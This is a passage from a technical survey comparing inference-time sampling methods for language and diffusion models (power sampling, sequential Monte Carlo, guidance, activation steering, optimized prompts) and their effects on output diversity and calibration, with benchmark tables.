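| Qwen3 8B, 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling in one case out of four, and in that case it only matched greedy decoding. GRPO stayed 6 to 14 points ahead. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a target that favors likely text probably encourages it.

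Another experiment suggests that power sampling may miss some useful token choices that reinforcement learning promotes. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3 4B write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the GRPO model's top token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. When they kept the GRPO model's usual opening word but used the base model's first choice at later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came from a few choices that the base model ranked lower. Power sampling can favor such a choice only if the base model assigns high probability to some continuation of it.

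The AIME result does not hold everywhere. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, ran Karan and Du's sampler 64 times on the 2026 competition with five small models. It beat sampling at temperature 0.25 for every model, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, but never scored above 9.5%.

Together, the tests support a narrower claim than Karan and Du's first results suggested. Power sampling makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, and it can approach the results of reinforcement learning when inconsistency is the model's main weakness. It adds at most a few points on hard competition problems.

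### Better cuts and fewer steps

Each Metropolis–Hastings step rewrites, on average, half of the text so far. For an answer of T tokens in blocks of B, with N steps per block, the sampler generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du report a ratio of 8.8 for a typical MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens. The steps must also run one after another, because each depends on the result of the last, so a user may wait a long time for an answer.

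Many of these steps change only details. If a 1,000-token proof commits to a method within its first ten tokens, only one random cut in a hundred falls early enough to change the method. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu therefore cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, suddenly rises. When they rewrote MATH-500 solutions from the points with the largest rises, 63% of the final answers in each group of rewrites were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest rises. The acceptance formula corrects for the uneven choice of cuts, so the target distribution stays the same.

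In an idealized model of reasoning, the number of steps needed with the new cuts provably grows with the number of real decisions in a text, while with random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. In practice, the new cuts raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9% on MATH-500 and from 8.2% to 9.4% on AIME 2026.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) uses entropy mainly to save time. Its sampler skips Metropolis–Hastings steps on blocks where the model was never uncertain, which are over half the blocks on HumanEval. On other blocks, it starts each rewrite just before an uncertain token and compares five new endings at once. With the fastest version, which rewrites only the current block, Qwen2.5-Math 7B ran 3.5 to 8.5 times faster on MATH-500 than with ordinary Metropolis–Hastings, and up to 12.6 times faster on HumanEval.

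The 8.5-fold figure required skipping so many blocks that accuracy fell. The method also only approximates the power distribution, because it omits the correction for its uneven choice of cuts. In Guo and colleagues' tests, though, when rewrites stayed within the current block, the texts had base-model probabilities statistically indistinguishable from those of the original sampler's texts. A version that could also rewrite earlier blocks produced detectably more probable texts than the original sampler.

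Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly instead of running a Markov chain. For each of the eight most likely continuations, their method simulates eight possible futures, raises each future's probability to the power α − 1, and averages the results. Using these noisy averages in a ratio introduces a bias, which they reduce with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. Leaving out the correction lowered accuracy by about 4% on average.

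This method guides generation token by token with log-probability as the reward, so it shifts the model's output distribution toward the same target as the MCMC sampler. It cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 in the best case, about 11 times faster, and from 0.63 minutes to 0.25 in the worst.

### Sequential Monte Carlo on text

SMC avoids the long chain by growing many texts side by side. Its partial texts are called particles. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use 64 of them to approximate the power distribution, in three repeated steps:

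1. Extend: the model adds a token to every particle, drawn at temperature 1/α.
2. Weight: the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by p(token)^α / q(token), where p is the base model's probability for the new token and q is its probability at the lower temperature.
3. Resample: if the weights have become too uneven, the sampler draws 64 new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Heavy particles are likely to get several copies, light ones tend to disappear, and all weights become equal again.

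When the texts are finished, the sampler returns one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. To decide when to resample, it scales the weights to add up to 1 and computes the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. This equals 64 when all 64 weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Azizi and colleagues check the effective sample size every 64 tokens and resample if it is below 32.

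At temperature 1/α, the factor in step 2 equals the sum of p^α over the whole vocabulary, whichever token is drawn. It therefore depends only on how concentrated the model's next-token distribution is. At α = 4, a choice between two equally likely tokens multiplies the weight by 0.125, and a choice between tokens at 90% and 10% multiplies it by 0.656. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other way of drawing the next token based on the text so far keeps the weights as stable at each step.

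In the toy example, about 11 of the 64 particles would start by planning and 53 by guessing. The next choice multiplies the weights of the planning particles by 0.815 and those of the guessing particles by 0.133. The planning particles then hold about 55% of the total weight, which matches the power distribution. With only four particles, almost half of all runs would contain no planning particle, and reweighting could not add one.

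Each round of resampling permanently eliminates some particles. In Azizi and colleagues' experiments, only about 14 of the 64 particles typically left any copies. After several rounds, all the particles may descend from one early ancestor, so they share its opening and differ only in how they continue. If that opening contains a mistake, SMC cannot repair it, whereas Metropolis–Hastings can still cut the text before the mistake and rewrite from there.

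In tests with Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH-500, dropping resampling altogether lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, because a few particles ended up with almost all the weight. Raising α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens gave 76.2%, compared with 74.0% when α was 4 throughout. The gradual increase helps because it delays the first eliminations, and early in a text the weights poorly predict which particles will turn out well.

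On Qwen2.5 7B, Power-SMC returned answers 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings across four benchmarks, and 17.6 times faster on MATH-500. It is faster because a graphics processor can extend 64 texts together almost as quickly as one. But it generates much more text in total than sampling a single answer does, well above the 8.8-fold increase that Karan and Du estimated for MCMC.

The next table compares the faster methods on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Each team timed its method against its own run of Metropolis–Hastings, so the speed-ups are only roughly comparable.

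| Method | Speed-up over Metropolis–Hastings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings (Karan and Du) | 1 | 74.8% |
| Simulated futures (Ji and colleagues) | about 11 | 75.8% |
| Power-SMC (Azizi and colleagues) | about 12 | 76.1% |
| Entropy-guided steps, current block only (Guo and colleagues) | 3.5 to 8.5 | up to 75.4% |

None of the faster methods loses accuracy here. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu implemented SMC and Ji and colleagues' method themselves, and found that neither consistently beat Metropolis–Hastings with random cuts. On MATH-500, SMC scored higher than Metropolis–Hastings for three of the five models and slightly lower for the other two.

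### Sequential Monte Carlo on images

For diffusion models, the particles are partly denoised images. Feynman–Kac steering runs several denoising processes in parallel and, at set points, estimates the final reward of each image. It then copies the promising images and drops the others. Since DDPM-style samplers add fresh noise at every step, the copies soon become different images.

The usual approach scores an estimate of the clean image, which is blurry in the early steps. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that such predictions were close to random at high noise levels, even for two-dimensional points. Early resampling can therefore eliminate good images by accident.

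*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) tested Feynman–Kac steering on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, counts, positions and colors. With four particles, steering scored 53.0 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 61.4 on the larger SDXL. Best-of-4 scored higher, at 53.9 and 63.0, with the same number of denoising steps, so resampling midway brought no benefit in these tests.

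Their own method, TrailMix, replaces the blurry estimate with a quick preview, made by finishing each image in a few coarse steps. At each pause it weights an image by

exp(β × current score − β_prev × previous score)

where β is the strength of steering and β_prev its value at the last pause. Subtracting the earlier term keeps the method from counting the same evidence twice. TrailMix scored 56.3 and 69.4 with 16% more denoising, which suggests that better estimates fix much of the problem.

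Jain and colleagues also observed the loss of variety that comes from too few ancestors. When they asked for even digits from a model of handwritten digits, a version of SMC with added guidance produced too many 2s and too few 4s. SMC also kept producing similar pictures when they asked for cars from a model of small photographs.

Their alternative, Diffusion Tree Sampling, keeps every partly denoised image it has produced and arranges them in a tree. Each branch is one possible denoising step. The method walks down from the root, choosing among branches at random in proportion to exp(λ × estimated value). At some point it adds a new branch, denoises from there to a finished image and scores that image. It then works back up the path and sets each value to

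(1/λ) ln(average of exp(λ × value) over the branches below)

This is the look-ahead average that exact guidance needs, estimated from finished images. Because the tree keeps its early branches, the sampler can return to one that looked bad at first if later results favor it, which is impossible in SMC. Jain and colleagues prove that the samples approach the tilted distribution as the tree grows.

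On digits and small photographs, the tree's images resembled real ones of the requested kind as closely as the best competing method's did, with up to ten times less computation. A variant that always follows the most valuable branch matched the rewards of best-of-n with up to five times less computation. But the tree has to grow large before it has an advantage. In Gourabathina and colleagues' test, with about 900 denoiser runs per prompt, Diffusion Tree Sampling scored 52.2 and 63.4 on GenEval, about the same as best-of-4. Images also repeat if a user draws many more samples than the tree has finished images.

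## What happens to diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for three things, and a method can raise one while lowering another. Output diversity is how much the returned answers vary when a user repeats the same prompt. Pool diversity is how much the candidates vary before a selection method picks one. Variety across prompts is how much the answers to different prompts differ, and it is low when a model gives every story the same opening.

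### Measures, and what pass@k misses

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of outputs. Ten equally likely answers have an effective number of 10. If one of them has 90% of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number is 1.7.

Entropy over whole texts counts two answers as different even if they differ only by a comma, so researchers also compare wording. Self-BLEU is the average overlap in short word sequences between each text and the others, and a high value means low diversity. The Vendi score works for images as well as text. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of outputs, scales the table's eigenvalues to add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy. The score is 1 for five identical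 images and 5 for five images with nothing in common. Recall is the share of real images that have a generated image close by. Precision, which measures quality, is the share of generated images that are close to real ones.

For reasoning problems, the usual figure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k

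Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that for a given k, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a pass@10 of 97%, whether it can produce one proof or twenty.

Researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on grade-school math, some with GRPO and some by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. With 32 attempts, both kinds solved about 97% of the test problems at least once (pass@32). But the GRPO models' correct solutions were less varied than the fine-tuned models', with a 15% lower share of unique three-word sequences. The gap was still 14% after the researchers cut all the solutions to the same length. The GRPO models also gave fewer distinct final answers, mostly because they were right more often. Training caused these differences, but pass@k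 would also not show a similar change caused by steering or guidance.

### How guidance narrows the output

Pfrommer and colleagues recount that the first papers on guidance showed it increases fidelity but reduces variety. FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, is best at weak guidance. The Inception Score, which mostly reflects the quality of individual images, keeps rising as guidance gets stronger.

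The loss of diversity differs from prompt to prompt. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026), Metzer, Elad and colleagues generated images with the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 at increasing CFG strengths γ. At γ = 1, the images for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At γ = 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, pictures of a corgi in space all showed the dog in the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. But pictures of houses still showed different buildings at γ = 13.

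Pfrommer and colleagues' solved model, from November 2026, explains why samples gather around the image that develops from a starting noise of zero. In that model, CFG would spread out the captioned images if the sampler started from noise with variance γ. But samplers start from noise with variance 1, so the samples concentrate near the middle of the enlarged distribution. The strength of this concentration depends on (γ − 1)/γ, which is always less than 1.

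They tested the prediction on FLUX Klein 9B with prompts whose images split about evenly between two kinds, such as an animal facing left or right. They used the same 512 starting noises at every guidance strength. As γ rose, more images were of the same kind as the zero-noise image, but some of the other kind remained even under strong guidance. Zero starting noise produced damaged images for some prompts, so they instead used noise with its coarse structure removed, which makes the test a little less direct.

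### The limit on the tradeoff

Metzer and colleagues calculated how much of this loss is unavoidable. They define the gain from guidance as the rise in the average of ln p(c|x), the log-probability that the model's implied classifier gives to the caption c, and compare it with the KL divergence from ordinary captioned samples (γ = 1). For a given divergence, no way of sampling the model can achieve a larger gain than the tilted distribution that CFG nominally targets. Along this limit, one more nat of gain at strength γ adds γ − 1 nats of divergence, so each further gain requires more divergence than the last.

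They then estimated the limit for real models from the difference between the captioned and uncaptioned predictions. For the class "zebra" in DiT-XL/2, an image model that takes class labels, CFG at γ = 3 took at least 10.1 nats to reach a gain that the tilt reached with 3.9. At γ = 5, CFG took at least 43 nats and the tilt took 11. CFG was worse than the limit in all ten classes tested for γ up to 3. At γ = 5, the estimates for three of the classes were too uncertain to tell whether it was.

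An identity connects these costs to diversity. For any distribution q of generated images,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|c)) + E_q[ln( p(x|c) / p(x) )]

The left side measures how far q has moved from the model's distribution without a caption, and it rises by the cost plus the gain as guidance strengthens. Even a perfect sampler therefore loses some of the model's range for every nat of alignment. For the zebra at γ = 3, CFG loses at least 6.2 nats more than necessary.

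However, a larger divergence doesn't always mean less variety. Metzer and colleagues split the divergence into narrowing, which lowers entropy, and moving, which shifts samples toward images that are improbable without the caption. Across 100 classes, the rank correlation between CFG's loss of range and its loss of Vendi score was about 0.5. The 6.2 nats are therefore clear evidence of inefficient sampling but weaker evidence of lost variety.

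Better guidance rules partly close the gap. Adaptive projected guidance, which modifies the correction that CFG adds, averaged about 5% more gain than CFG at equal cost across six DiT-XL/2 classes, though it did worse on one. On three FLUX.2 prompts, the improvement was 20% to 30%.

### Diverse starting noise

Another approach keeps the guidance formula but changes the sampler's starting noise. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) found in *Initialization is Half the Battle* that prompts gave less varied images when guidance pulled strongly on the starting noise. Their method, DivIn, measures this pull as the distance between the estimates of the clean image with and without the caption at the first step. It adjusts the noise to weaken the pull, while a second term and some added randomness keep the result close to ordinary noise. One such adjustment adds about 3% to the generation time.

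The table compares DivIn with two methods that act during denoising. CADS adds noise to the caption's representation in the early steps, and interval guidance applies CFG only at intermediate noise levels. The first three result columns use Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten images per class, and the last uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 with four images per prompt.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Vendi score (of 10) | Vendi score (of 4) |
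|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CFG | 0.503 | 0.833 | 4.27 | 1.80 |
| CADS | 0.528 | 0.832 | 4.38 | 1.88 |
| Interval guidance | 0.564 | 0.826 | 4.59 | 1.96 |
| DivIn | 0.569 | 0.825 | 4.69 | 1.86 |
| DivIn and interval guidance | 0.576 | 0.825 | 4.73 | 1.97 |

DivIn does slightly better than interval guidance on the older model, but on the newer one interval guidance improves the Vendi score more than twice as much as DivIn and needs no extra computation. With either method, four images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 are still less diverse than two fully distinct ones.

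DivIn treats each starting noise separately. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) instead adjusts all the starting noises in a batch together, so that the clean estimates span as large a volume as possible. Lee, Cha and colleagues argue in the paper that methods which only sum pairwise differences can miss a batch that varies in just one or two ways. With five images per prompt, their method raised the Vendi score from 4.74 to 4.80 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 4.25 to 4.40 on Stable Diffusion 3, where the average ImageReward score fell from 1.05 to 1.01. Optimizing volume added little at this batch size, since using a simple sum of pairwise similarities also reached 4.80 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

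Small gains of this kind can still be useful. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 37 pet breeds, using one real photograph and 16 generated images per breed. Its accuracy was 54.2% with images from their method and 52.2% with ordinary generated images.

### Selection discards the variety it needs

Best-of-n doesn't change the diversity of the candidate pool, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the base model, but it does change the diversity of the returned answers. The table shows the effective number of returned outputs, calculated from the best-of-n formulas, for Wahi's toy model with five outputs and for a model with a very large number of equally likely outputs. The second model's entropy falls by exactly the KL divergence.

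| n | Toy model: effective number returned | Many equal outputs: share of effective number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 53% |
| 16 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 1024 | 1.0 | 0.3% |

In the toy model, a little selection increases output diversity, because half of the base model's samples are the same worthless output and best-of-2 replaces many of them with rarer ones. With enough samples, best-of-n returns the same top-scoring output almost every time. The effective number of different outputs among the candidates, before selection, is 3.1 for every n.

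How this narrowing looks to a user depends on the scorer. Suppose half the doctors a model draws are women. If the scorer rates only sharpness, and sharpness is unrelated to who is in the picture, the returned doctors are as varied as the candidates, however large n is. If the scorer instead ranks every picture of a man above every picture of a woman, best-of-4 returns a woman only when all four candidates are women, which happens one time in sixteen.

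Selection can improve on a single sample only when the candidates differ. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, argue that when all the runs follow the same line of thought, the selector has only paraphrases to choose from, and drawing more samples does not help. For example, in one of their baselines, Qwen3 1.7B wrote 20 tests for each of a set of programs, and they measured the share of the programs' lines that the tests ran. At a temperature of 0.2, one test per program ran 4.70% of the lines and all 20 together ran 4.71%. At a temperature of 1.0, one test ran 57% and all 20 ran 60%.

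Sharpening the generator before applying best-of-n may reduce the gain from selection, because the samples differ less from one another. Sequential Monte Carlo can also lose diversity, since resampling may leave every particle descended from one ancestor.

### Steering candidates apart

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every answer. Zhu and colleagues add a different vector to each of several answers that the model is writing in parallel. If the columns of H are the answers' current activations and the columns of V are the added vectors, they choose V to make

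det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V))

as large as possible, with all the vectors the same length and at right angles to each other. This determinant is the squared volume that the activations span, and it is zero if two of them point in the same direction. An exact solution at every token would be too slow, so the method takes one large step toward it. For Qwen3 1.7B, this added about a second to the nine seconds that each question took.

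At a temperature of 1.0, the steered tests ran 91% of the program lines, compared with 60% for ordinary sampling. One steered test per program ran 82%, compared with 57% for one ordinary test, and the share of tests that executed without errors rose from 12% to 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better tests. Variety contributed less, since the other 19 tests added 9 points instead of 3. With Google's Gemma 1.1 2B, steering raised the share of lines run from 5% to 35%, but the share of tests with valid syntax fell from 90% to 80%.

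On a second benchmark, where models generate scientific ideas, a judge model scored the number and variety of the ideas out of 10. Steering raised the score of Qwen2.5 3B from 2.7 to 5.1 at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of 1.0, ordinary sampling scored 5.4 and steering raised that to 5.8. Raising the temperature without steering therefore gives much of the same gain as steering at low temperature.

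*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to math problems, recomputing the vectors only every 500 tokens. With each method at its best of five temperatures, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once with steering and 23.3% without it, a difference of one problem out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most a few points in either direction, and the variety of the solutions, as rated by a judge model, barely changed. These results give little evidence that spreading the activations apart made the reasoning more varied.

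Both teams present their methods as ways to improve best-of-n, but neither had a reward model choose among the candidates. Khanh and colleagues report pass@N, which assumes a perfect selector. A real selector might make worse choices from a more varied pool if the unusual candidates include mistakes that it scores too highly.

### Steering toward one concept

Steering every answer with the same vector tends to reduce variety across prompts. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, toward four faults: toxicity, flattery, hallucination, and answers that contradict a given document. They wanted examples for training classifiers to detect these faults. They measured diversity by generating one answer to each of 100 prompts and checking how well the whole set compressed, since repetitive text compresses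 well.

The sets of answers became less diverse as steering got stronger in every combination of model and fault except flattery in the smaller model, or seven of the eight. The variety of vocabulary within each answer declined much less. Someone reading the answers one at a time could therefore miss the repetition across the set, because each answer looks normal.

The loss of diversity may also have affected the classifiers trained on steered text. Deshpande and colleagues trained 136 of them, and 41 did better than a classifier trained on text from a prompted model. The best ones were mostly trained on moderately steered text. When steering changed a single layer, a combined score for steering success, coherence and diversity predicted classifier accuracy fairly well, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. The correlations were weaker when steering changed every layer. The comparison with prompting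 does not isolate the effect of diversity, because steered and prompted text also differ in other ways.

### Optimized prompts

Prompt optimization lacks comparable measurements. Agrawal and colleagues judged GEPA's prompts by their task scores, which don't show whether repeated answers became more alike. The search neither rewards variety in those answers nor directly penalizes it.

The closest evidence comes from human-written prompts. Metzer and colleagues compared increasingly specific prompts, from "an animal" to "a dog" to "a golden retriever". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, each added detail moved the images further from the model's uncaptioned distribution, even without guidance. GEPA can turn a one-line instruction into a page, so its prompts may narrow the answers in the same way. A prompt can also include an explicit request for variety, so it is hard to predict whether diversity will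 rise or fall on a given task.

### Diversity at equal reward or equal divergence

For a given win rate, best-of-n is within a few hundredths of a nat of the smallest possible divergence. CFG is much less efficient, as the zebra example shows, and reward guidance shrinks the variance too far even in the simple Gaussian case. Selection therefore wastes less diversity than guidance, but it is a practical replacement only for small changes. Matching CFG's gain for the zebra at γ = 3 requires a divergence of at least 3.9 nats. Choosing among n samples cannot produce a divergence above ln n, so a selection method would need at least 50 images for each one it returned. At γ = 5 the minimum divergence is 11 nats, which would require about 60,000 images.

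Comparing the two methods at equal divergence from the base model would not show which one preserves more diversity, because the same divergence can raise or lower it. In the toy model, best-of-2 moves 0.14 nats from the base model and becomes more diverse. A fair test would tune guidance and best-of-n on the same model until they reached the same average reward, then compare the recall or Vendi scores of the returned images. No published study appears to have done this. Li and colleagues compare diversity at equal precision, but only among shifting methods, and Metzer and colleagues measure only guidance rules. For text, the missing experiment would compare the diversity of steered or prompted answers with that of best-of-n answers that score equally well on the same reward.

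## What happens to calibration

When a model gives ten different answers to the same question, the user has reason to doubt all of them. A method that makes the ten answers agree removes that warning, even if the shared answer is wrong.

### Frequencies, stated confidence and scores

Calibration can refer to answer frequencies, stated confidence or scores. An answer's frequency is its share of the samples, and it is calibrated if it matches how often that answer is right. In a multiple-choice test, a developer can read the share from the probabilities the model gives to the options. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. *Position* (2026) checks that number against the model's accuracy over repeated samples of the same question. The score is the proxy reward of the output a selection method returns, and it is calibrated if it matches that output's true quality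 on average.

Researchers often measure the first two with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a model is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time, its ECE is 30 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

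A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 20% of the time and assigns 20% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.16, while a model that assigned 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would score 0.

A model may be miscalibrated before anyone shifts its output distribution or selects among its samples. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points.

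### Sharpening without new evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model gives one of them in 70% of its samples, and on questions like this the leading answer is right 70% of the time. Raising both shares to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the leading answer a share of

0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.97

Sharpening does not change the evidence for the answer, which is still right on only 70% of such questions. The accuracy of a single sample does improve, from 58% for the base model (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to 69% after sharpening. A developer who measured only accuracy would therefore miss the loss of calibration.

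This example simplifies the power distribution by sharpening the probabilities of answers directly. Karan and Du sharpen the probabilities of whole texts, so the result also depends on how many different solutions lead to each answer. Suppose the majority answer's 70% is divided equally among seven solutions, while the minority answer's 30% comes from a single solution. At α = 4, the minority answer then gets 92% of the samples.

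Best-of-n also changes how often each answer is returned. If a model gives one answer in 70% of samples and another in the remaining 30%, best-of-4 returns the first answer 99% of the time when the scorer always ranks it higher. When the scorer always ranks the second answer higher, best-of-4 returns the first only 24% of the time.

A majority vote over many samples returns the leading answer almost every time, even more often than 97% of the time. But voting involves counting the samples, so the system can report the original 70% along with the answer.

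### Agreement as a confidence estimate

The vote share is a rough estimate when samples are few. With 16 samples, the estimate of a true share of 70% has a standard error of about 11 points. The leader's share also tends to be too high, because an answer can lead partly by luck. If two answers are equally likely, the leader among 16 samples averages a 60% share.

Even so, measuring agreement among samples often works better than asking the model how confident it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Overall, confidence estimated from repeated samples was better calibrated than stated confidence, though it took more compute. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) compared several ways of estimating confidence and found that stated confidence did worst at every level of accuracy.

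Agreement among samples misleads when they share a mistake. Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when models reason first, which suggests that a vote share could overstate accuracy on the questions a model still gets wrong. Varying the prompt does not reliably solve this. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) measured agreement across five wordings of the same question about cause and effect, and found that the reliability of that agreement depended on the model and the dataset.

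### Guidance and known odds

Few image prompts have a correct frequency to compare a model's outputs with, so *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes with known odds, such as a die landing in a box or a ball falling through rows of pegs. Six video models each generated 32 videos per scene from the same first frame and prompt, with only the random seed changing, and a vision-language model read the outcome from the last frame. Most combinations of model and scene were significantly miscalibrated. In the most extreme case, every readable die throw from Google's Veo 3.1 showed the same face.

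With only 32 videos per scene, the test reliably detects only large errors. It also provides little evidence about guidance. Every model in the main comparison ran at its default settings, so the miscalibration could come from training, and the researchers could vary the guidance strength in only one of the six models.

Weather forecasting offers a more direct test of how guidance affects calibration. Forecasters can run a diffusion model many times to get an ensemble of forecasts, whose spread should match the typical error. *Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026), a study of forecasts of the energy available to thunderstorms, measured the ratio of spread to error at sixteen guidance strengths for every day of summer 2022. Weaker guidance gave more varied forecasts, but below 0.5 they became less accurate because the model was not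 using the short-range forecast it needed as input. Tuning guidance this way requires an observed outcome to compare against, which forecasters eventually have but which doesn't exist for a prompt like a picture of a doctor.

Classifier guidance also depends on the calibration of the classifier. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that classifiers can assign a probability near 1 to an image's class while the image still lacks detail. The gradient of ln p(c|x) then nearly vanishes, and guidance has little effect on the remaining steps. Fine-tuning the classifier for better calibration improved FID by about 3%. That result does not show whether any particular outcome appeared with the right frequency.

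### Steering and confidence

Steering can disturb answer probabilities as a side effect. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) compared inference-time intervention, which steers some attention heads toward truthful answers, with ordinary prompts containing worked examples. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, the intervention left Mistral 7B's accuracy at about 61.4% but raised its ECE from 3.2 to 12.0 points, though the Brier score improved from 0.197 to 0.178. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, ECE fell from 32.9 to 12.2 points while accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

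A model's stated confidence is easy to steer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how likely they were to solve a problem, without having them solve it. They built a steering vector from the activations behind high and low ratings. Mistral 7B's average confidence on MATH problems was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering. Accuracy did not change, because the model solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run. When they steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, accuracy fell.

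The researchers then used the same vector to improve calibration. A probe, a linear formula applied to the model's activations, estimated how often the model would solve each problem. They calibrated the probe on held-out problems, then chose a steering strength for each new problem to move the model's stated confidence to the probe's estimate. ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral 7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. The information in the steered confidence comes from the probe, so a developer could skip the steering and report the probe's estimate directly.

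In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found ten components that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They subtracted a confidence direction from each, using the same strength (α) for every question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 49.2 points to 11.1 at α = 0.5, then rose to 17.0 at α = 0.8. Llama 3.2 3B reached an ECE of 2.0 at α = 0.6, but its Brier score was better at α = 0.5 (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger setting may have pushed all of Llama's confidence ratings toward the same low number, which matches average accuracy but gives less information about individual answers.

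### Optimized prompts

*How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) reports that most prompt optimizers target accuracy and ignore calibration. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri et al., 2026) tests two that use calibration: a version of GEPA that includes confidence in its written feedback, and the paper's own method, RPT, which also uses the Brier score to choose the final prompt. The table gives results for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 rewriting the prompts. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several texts, and Formula tests financial calculations.

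| Task | Method | Wrong answers, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | GEPA with confidence feedback | 42.4%, 33.2% | 0.410, 0.296 |
| HotPotQA | RPT | 44.5%, 31.6% | 0.438, 0.241 |
| Formula | GEPA with confidence feedback | 26.5%, 24.5% | 0.262, 0.246 |
| Formula | RPT | 27.7%, 16.0% | 0.272, 0.129 |

A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a Brier score equal to its error rate. Before optimization, every score is close to the corresponding error rate. GEPA's scores remain fairly close to the error rate afterwards, so most of their improvement comes from fewer mistakes. RPT's scores fall further below it, particularly on HotPotQA, which suggests that the model's stated confidence became more informative.

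Changing the prompt by hand gives less consistent results. In *SteerConf* (2025), telling GPT-3.5 to be very cautious or very confident moved its stated confidence in the intended direction on most datasets, but milder wording sometimes moved it the other way. Neither *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* nor *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* found a prompt style that consistently improved calibration.

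### The winner's curse

The selected sample's score tends to be too high, even if the scorer has no systematic bias. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, an effect called the winner's curse.

Suppose each output's proxy reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the output with the highest proxy reward from 16 samples gives an average proxy reward of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in proxy reward, so the selected output's true quality averages only half of that, or 1.25.

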